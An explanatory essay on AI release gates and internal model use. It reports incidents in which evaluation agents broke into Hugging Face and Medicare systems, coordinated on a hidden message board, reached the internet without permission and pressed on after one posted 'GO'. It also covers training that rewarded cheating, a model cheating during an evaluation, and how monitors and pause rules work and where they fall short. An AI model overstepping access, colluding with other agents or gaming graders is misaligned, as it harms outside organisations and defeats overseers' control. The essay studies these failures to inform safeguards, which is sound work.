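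The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

A research prototype was behind most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is a product, played a smaller part. OpenAI (2026) wrote in an early account that the prototype was "never intended for public release", so no release gate applied to it, and a larger regression test or a better reviewer at that gate would have made no difference.

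The testing itself caused the harm. A company has to know how well a model can hack before it can choose suitable safeguards, so OpenAI had switched off some of its usual protections to measure the models' full ability. It later found that adding ChatGPT's normal software and instructions could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during this test. That is good for customers, but it also means that testing a model in the form customers get may reveal little about how it behaves inside the company. A company that responds to faster development by running more tests will also run unproven models more often.

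Faulty or impossible tasks can make this worse. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the attack. The agents rarely gave up, and some tried increasingly risky methods. An impossible task makes an ordinary benchmark's score less accurate, but here it gave capable agents a reason to keep looking for a workaround.

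Some agents called the attack unethical and declined to take part. Another doubted that it had permission but continued after a fellow agent posted "GO".

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents shared information. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents using the message board but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, Axios reports.

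On July 4 the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team fixed some of the weaknesses and the evaluations resumed, but the people leading that response didn't know how significant the agents' communication was. By July 8 the agents were back on the internet, and on July 11 they got into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI began to uncover the attack on July 19, after another alert.

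OpenAI accepts that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response. Outsiders can't judge how unreasonable the June decision was, because OpenAI hasn't said how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. But the sequence shows that once a problem is detected, someone still has to understand what it means and have the authority to stop the work.

Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI was already using AI to monitor the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. It says the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the attack, so the July version might not have done as well.

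### A breach during ordinary work

An incident before the Hugging Face attack suggests that companies need to isolate more than hacking tests like the one that led to that attack. On June 19 an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. At the Medicare portal it obtained both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age.

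OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. It emailed the Australian agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach, using an address for tips from the public. Agency staff first saw the message about 36 hours later.

OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or other personal information. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar statement from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, with the caveat "at this stage". Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Albanese was unhappy with the delay.

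Anthropic and Google have disclosed similar incidents. Claude gained access to three outside organizations during testing, and a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems before release. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

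These cases show that harm can occur without a release. They don't show how often, because outsiders learn only of incidents that a company, a victim or a journalist discovers and reports. The known damage has been limited. No one is known to have been injured, and the Medicare portal held statistics rather than patients' files.

### How a flaw could reach the next model

An internal model can also do harm through the models it helps build. It may write the code that trains its successor, create the data and tasks used in training, and write the tests that the successor has to pass. Any flaw in the internal model could pass through each of these into the successor before anyone evaluates the successor.

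Suppose an internal model tends to treat a task as finished once the visible tests pass. Researchers ask it to make 1,000 training environments, each with a task and an automatic grader. In 50 of them, the grader accepts a fake solution. Its successor trains repeatedly in these environments and earns rewards for cheating. If the same model writes the final evaluation, that test may accept the fake solutions too.

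Companies already do some of this work with AI. An employee of a leading AI company told CSET's workshop about using internal AI tools to make around 1,000 reinforcement learning environments for future models, far more than a person could have made alone. Companies also use AI models on a massive scale to filter training data, grade answers and help with safety training.

OpenAI has also seen training encourage cheating. In a training run that contributed to the Hugging Face prototype, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools. One agent, asked to recreate a software package, found a way to copy the original and received a high reward. OpenAI thinks rewarding such behavior may have contributed to what the prototype did in July. It doesn't say that an AI model built the faulty task, so this is evidence that a bad training task can teach cheating, but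 not that one model passed the habit to another.

| Step in the argument | Status |
|---|---|
| AI writes code and makes training tasks for new models | Observed |
| Badly designed training tasks can reward cheating | Observed |
| An internal model's flaw reaches its successor through this work | Argued |
| Inherited flaws become more common with each generation | Argued |
| A model deliberately shapes its successor to serve its own goals | Argued; CSET calls it hypothetical |

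Whether inherited flaws would build up depends on how many each model passes on and how many people remove. In a simple model, let *rₙ* be how often generation *n* shows the flaw. Then

$$r_{n+1} = m(1-d)\,r_n + b$$

Here *b* is how often the flaw would appear in a new model anyway, and *m* is how strongly the old model passes on its flaw. People catch and remove a share *d* of what the old model passes on before it affects the new model.

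The flaw levels off if *m*(1 − *d*) is below 1 and keeps growing if it is above 1. Suppose *b* is 1 failure per 1,000 tasks and *m* is 1.5. If people remove half of the inherited flaw, the failure rate settles at 4 per 1,000. If they remove only a fifth, the rate reaches about 26 per 1,000 by the tenth generation and keeps rising.

These numbers are invented, and no company has published a measurement of *m*. It could be well below 1, since a model that cheats on its own tasks may still write sound graders for others. Companies also train each new model to correct faults they found in the last one. In Gray Swan's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated far less often than Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic was using AI heavily in its research by then. This is some evidence that this flaw is not growing steadily, but a test of visible cheating could miss cheating that a model had learned to hide.

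The timing of tests matters because a flaw that a company finds at release may already have affected the next model's code and data. The company could check that work for damage, but it would have to know which parts the flawed model had produced or changed.

### Moving the gate earlier

The natural response is to move the checks earlier. A company can test a model before staff use it, keep testing it during training and monitor what it does inside the company. This is a good response, and OpenAI had already done part of it by simulating employees' sessions before giving them GPT-5.5 as a coding agent.

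Other industries have rules for dangerous research as well as for finished products. A laboratory that studies a dangerous virus, for example, needs containment from the start, even if it never sells a vaccine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes proposals to borrow from the rules for nuclear reactor research and for work with biological agents and toxins.

Even an early test has to run an untested model, so the test environment must be secure before the first test begins. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment that its models escaped from in July, but the models found weaknesses that nobody had known about. Formal verification could rule out some such weaknesses, but only in the parts of the system that the proof covers.

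A single early test isn't enough either, because training keeps changing the model. OpenAI found that serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents became more common during a training run that contributed to the prototype. A model that passed a test at the start of such a run could have failed it at the end.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any readable reasoning. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

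For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, by contrast, the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious, so an agent could have about an hour before anyone stops it. That would have been soon enough in July, because the attack developed over days, but it may not be for faster agents. The investigators also rely partly on models' written reasoning, which OpenAI's chief scientist considers less and less reliable. The detectors that inspect internal activity may partly make up for this, but OpenAI hasn't reported how often they miss something.

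OpenAI is also changing what it trains models to do. Its graders increasingly check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. They reward an agent for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. This addresses the behavior behind the July attack more directly than monitoring does.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, under which they promise to reassess risks after serious incidents, report cyber incidents and add safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. In its August risk report, Anthropic also considered the danger of using its models to automate its own research. But a report or reassessment acts as a gate only if the company holds the model back until the work is complete.

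### What the pause changed

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments and expand its monitoring. It also deactivated the prototype. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

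The attack was only one reason for OpenAI's new precautions. On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold that OpenAI's safety policy sets for hacking ability. OpenAI then restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

OpenAI found that the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week. The amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

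So restricting the most dangerous model slowed work on that model much more than it slowed research overall. A safety rule may be right to do this if the other models are less dangerous. But a company that wants time for its safety work to catch up can't assume it will get that time by restricting one model. Researchers could use the spare computing power to make another model more capable, and the same restrictions might not apply to that model until it crossed a threshold too.

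### What the law requires

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, covers internal use. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms".

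Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The text of the law on CounselStack requires a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. On the three-month schedule, staff could use a model for six weeks, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview, before the next summary was due.

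SB 53 doesn't require a model to pass any particular test before staff use it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That is far more than any known harm from the 2026 incidents.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it and say whether it involved internal use. But loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare breach is known to have caused either. OpenAI may still have had to report them, because the law has other grounds for reporting.

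Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build the most advanced models must look for and limit serious risks, such as loss of control. The European Commission told Tech Policy Press that these duties begin with a model's large pre-training run and last until the model is retired (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If that is right, the duties cover months of internal use before launch.

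But the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers the 2026 incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some argue the exemption puts testing outside the law. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around placing something on the market. On this view, OpenAI's prototype is a hard case for the Commission because the company never meant to sell it.

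The other view is that a company can break its duty to assess risks while doing internal research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking have suggested the incidents might count as such a breach. The Commission had judged the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. In early December it was still assessing their replies. It could open formal investigations that month or in January, and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

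The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. These powers do little about a model that was never on the market, and a company can shut that model down and use another. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, thinks regulators should specify what precautions they could require instead, such as restricting a model's internet access until the company has fixed its safety problems.

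## Who can stop a release, and on what evidence

A test controls a release only if a bad result stops the release. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update that flattered users, but the company launched it anyway. Unclear results are harder to handle because someone has to decide whether a company may release a model unless it is shown to be dangerous, or must first show that it is safe.

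The leading companies publish safety policies that set capability thresholds in advance for the most severe dangers, but they rely mostly on managers' judgment for ordinary quality.

### Thresholds for research automation

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, sets a threshold for automated AI research that the company can cross in two ways. The first is if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that overall AI abilities are improving twice as fast as before, or that Anthropic expects them to. For this second route, automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

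Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard. If better algorithms and more hardware together used to multiply effective computing power by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 in a year, because two years of progress would fit into one.

Anthropic has twice clarified this threshold in ways that make it harder to cross. Readers of the February version noticed that doubling could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. Under that reading, the company might already have crossed the threshold, because its research staff had estimated in March that AI let them produce about four times as much. In July, Anthropic added that a steady overall pace doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI. It explains that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult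 to operationalize". That is a fair reason, but a month later the company's central estimate was that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of just under two.

METR's later estimate can't settle the matter either, because its confidence interval leaves plenty of room on both sides of two.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or new generations of models arriving, for several months, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development,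 even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, also has two levels. Google reaches the lower one when using a model to speed up AI development has led to "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The framework gives no number for "substantially". At the higher level, a model can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. A release test alone can't establish the lower level, because that level depends on what has already happened inside the company. The framework therefore lets Google use records of its own progress as well as test scores.

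| Company | Who makes the final decision | Who can change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| OpenAI | The company's leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI |
| Google | "The appropriate governance function" | Google, with a review by "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" |

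Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, normally learn of a decision after the two executives have made it. But the board and the Trust must approve the decision themselves if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

None of the three policies gives an outside reviewer the power to stop a release. Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Trust requests one, or if a model has crossed the research-automation threshold and the published risk report leaves out too much for readers to judge it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, but they normally receive the report after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have future outside reviews finished before the board's review.

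Google's safeguards apply to public releases and high-risk internal use, but "not further development", so training can continue after a model crosses either level. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls the framework's governance section thin and objects that the company still relies on internal judgment. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a similar complaint about OpenAI. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking and for deliberate underperformance on tests, but its system card lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement.

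Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) proposed the much stricter rule that a company should pause once it sees three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The company could continue only with strong protections, including an outside organization that signs off on major decisions. The paper, which Forethought called a rough research note, would let a company exceed this limit if it would otherwise fall behind a clearly less cautious rival.

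### The promise to pause

Until February 24, 2026, Anthropic's policy committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause", and cited stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation.

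Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

The current policy makes narrower promises about models that cross the research-automation threshold. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk and Anthropic can't yet do the same. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in a close race against careless rivals, though it remains free to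 pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

People disagree about what the old promise was for. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, defends the change. It says one original goal was to push companies to prepare safeguards in time, and that a commitment that isn't ironclad still does this if falling short would be embarrassing. A critic replied in the essay's discussion that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

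A pause by one company might achieve little, and Anthropic announced the change openly. But the episode shows that a voluntary rule can stop a release only while the company keeps the rule, and a company has the most reason to drop it when stopping would hurt the company most.

### A right conclusion with weak support

Anthropic's replacement for the old rule relies on written arguments about risk. The company published one in February 2026, concluding that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

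Anthropic's evidence included a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

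One answer can matter a lot in a small survey. If 15 researchers all say that a model couldn't do their job, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 18% of the whole research staff think it could. If one of the 15 had not replied but would have said yes, counting that answer would raise the limit to 28%.

METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

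Some of that evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but a company that reaches the right answer with a weak argument may reuse that argument for a later model and be wrong. The outside review worked well as a check on the reasoning, but it came too late to block the release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the review.

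### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing test

Another dispute that February concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had just released and the first it rated High for hacking ability. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of launching the model without the extra safeguards its safety framework required for such models. Those safeguards were meant to prevent models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Since January, SB 53 has required large AI companies to follow their own published frameworks, so breaking the framework would break the law.

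OpenAI replied that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said proxy tests had not shown this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model.

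But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the company therefore couldn't prove the model lacked it, especially since an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks independently. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project said that even if it was, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

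The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public decision is known to have followed. A violation could bring fines in the millions of dollars. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law demands little, since a company can choose and change its own plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

Companies can also separate their voluntary commitments from their legal ones. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework for California and EU requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. Regulators may find it harder to enforce a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy.

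### Treating doubt as a reason to stop

OpenAI handled doubt differently in August, when it restricted Astra because "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". By September 1 it had more evidence and rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. The rating didn't prevent Astra's release, but OpenAI had to add stronger safeguards first.

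This is how a threshold should work when tests are imperfect. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had treated the lack of a positive result as enough. The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because OpenAI's experts believed the Codex model lacked autonomy, and because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between the two decisions.

Some experts thought OpenAI should have acted sooner. After the July attack, OpenAI was still rating GPT-5.6 as High. Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about "how this threshold works". Another expert suggested that Critical might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, such as one that gives deep control of a computer's operating system. If experts can't tell whether a real attack crosses the threshold, OpenAI has a lot of freedom to decide when it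 has been crossed.

In February, Anthropic said that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier research-automation threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it liked. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold. The report gives outsiders something to check, but publishing it doesn't by itself delay a release.

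Who produces the evidence also matters. The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### How long testers get

A company can weaken a test by leaving too little time for it, even without changing any threshold. Suppose testers have a 10% chance each day of finding a serious flaw. They have a 96% chance of finding it in 30 days, but only a 52% chance in seven. Four teams working for a week would do almost as well as one team working for a month, provided they don't all try the same things.

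There is little evidence on actual testing times. In April 2025, METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini compared with the earlier o1. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR expected more testing effort would produce higher scores. A rushed test of dangerous abilities can therefore make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of companies' answers about their safety practices, OpenAI said it had given outside testers early versions of o3 as well as the final candidate. Both accounts can be true, because results from an early version may not hold for the released one.

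By June 2026 METR had much better access. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, a version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. But the model cheated, so METR still couldn't get a robust measurement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication, and more time wouldn't have solved either problem.

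These cases are too few to show a trend, and the companies don't publish comparable figures for each release. Faster releases probably leave less time, as AISI fears, but nobody outside the companies can measure how much less.

METR has tried to avoid the problem by not tying its reviews to launches. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR plans to repeat such reviews periodically, which include models that the public may never get. But a periodic review can miss a model that a company builds and starts using between reviews. Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every three to six months, and if the pace of progress has doubled, six months now brings as much progress as a year did before.

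### What it costs to wait, and to ship too early

Companies have strong reasons not to wait. After the July attack, OpenAI said that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI wrote into its framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. In judging the risk of misuse, Google considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

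Each of these clauses is defensible, because one company's caution protects nobody if a dangerous ability is already freely available. But together they mean that a single careless developer could give the other companies a reason to lower their standards.

The usual reply is that a bad release is expensive too. Customers canceled their Claude Code subscriptions when the product got worse, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update that embarrassed it. A company that cares only about its own money should delay a release if

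$$p \, d \, C > D$$

where *p* is the chance that the release has a serious fault, *d* is the chance that more testing would find it, *C* is what the fault would cost the company, and *D* is what the delay would cost.

Suppose *p* is 5%, *d* is 50% and *C* is $400 million. The company should then accept a delay that costs up to $10 million. But if the fault would do $4 billion of total damage, mostly to other people, society would want the company to accept a delay that costs up to $100 million. The reply is convincing for ordinary quality problems, where the company loses the customers it disappoints. It is much weaker for catastrophic harm, because the company would bear only a small part of the damage. Fines and legal liability can narrow that gap by increasing *C*.

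*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of limits. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. The plan leaves open where the first limit would be and how a company would pass the check.

### Outside auditors

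Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

Outside auditors would mainly help by making the checks more independent. Someone who doesn't share the company's hopes for a model is more likely to notice when a missing answer has been counted as a no. Auditors could also give release rules somewhat more authority, since managers may find it harder to ignore a rule when an outsider will report whether they followed it.

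How much auditors help depends on what they audit. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. A company with a weak rule can pass such a review by following the rule. Under the accord, minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before the standards exist.

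Companies also influence the terms of outside assessments. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time for the company to fix problems before the assessors publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but if the problem is a flaw in the model's behavior, users could learn of it only after they have relied on the model. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes going further than an audit by having independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

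### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a company and see its models before release. In September 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give them "employee level" access at OpenAI. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

This remedy could repair the validity and gate premises. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. They will also study whether training encourages this, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. A tester who sees only the finished product can answer few of these questions. Transluce's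 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating.

Critics say OpenAI's pilot gives evaluators less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had described. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of groups but wrote that the program does not meet Altman's commitment, even if it plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the accord. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on December 4 that the narrower access might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

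Apollo did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This is valuable because readers can otherwise mistake a lack of findings for proof that no problems exist. But the right doesn't give the evaluators a say in what happens next. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

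### A waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a third remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The wait would make the gate's premise hold by putting checks before the model's most consequential internal use. It would also guarantee testers a minimum amount of time, which would help make the tests more sensitive. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60.

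A fixed wait also limits the pace of development, and its effect grows as AI makes research faster. If a company takes 180 days to build each generation and then waits 75 days before building the next, the wait reduces its pace by 29%. If automation cuts the building time to 60 days, the same wait reduces the pace by 56%. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait. Forethought gives a reason to want such a limit. When progress is very fast, a company may have too little time to rerun its tests, consult outsiders or hear from employees who think it is breaking its own rules.

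David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). Large companies could withstand a long wait more easily than small ones, but the wait would apply only to companies that build much stronger models, and few small companies do.

The proposal also depends on what counts as "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by making ten small improvements instead of one large one, unless the rule compares each model with the last one that went through a full wait. Anthropic's trouble defining "dramatic acceleration" suggests this wording would cause disputes too. Under Amodei's plan, the government would enforce such rules and have the power to block risky training. Without an outside enforcer, each company would decide for itself when the wait applied.
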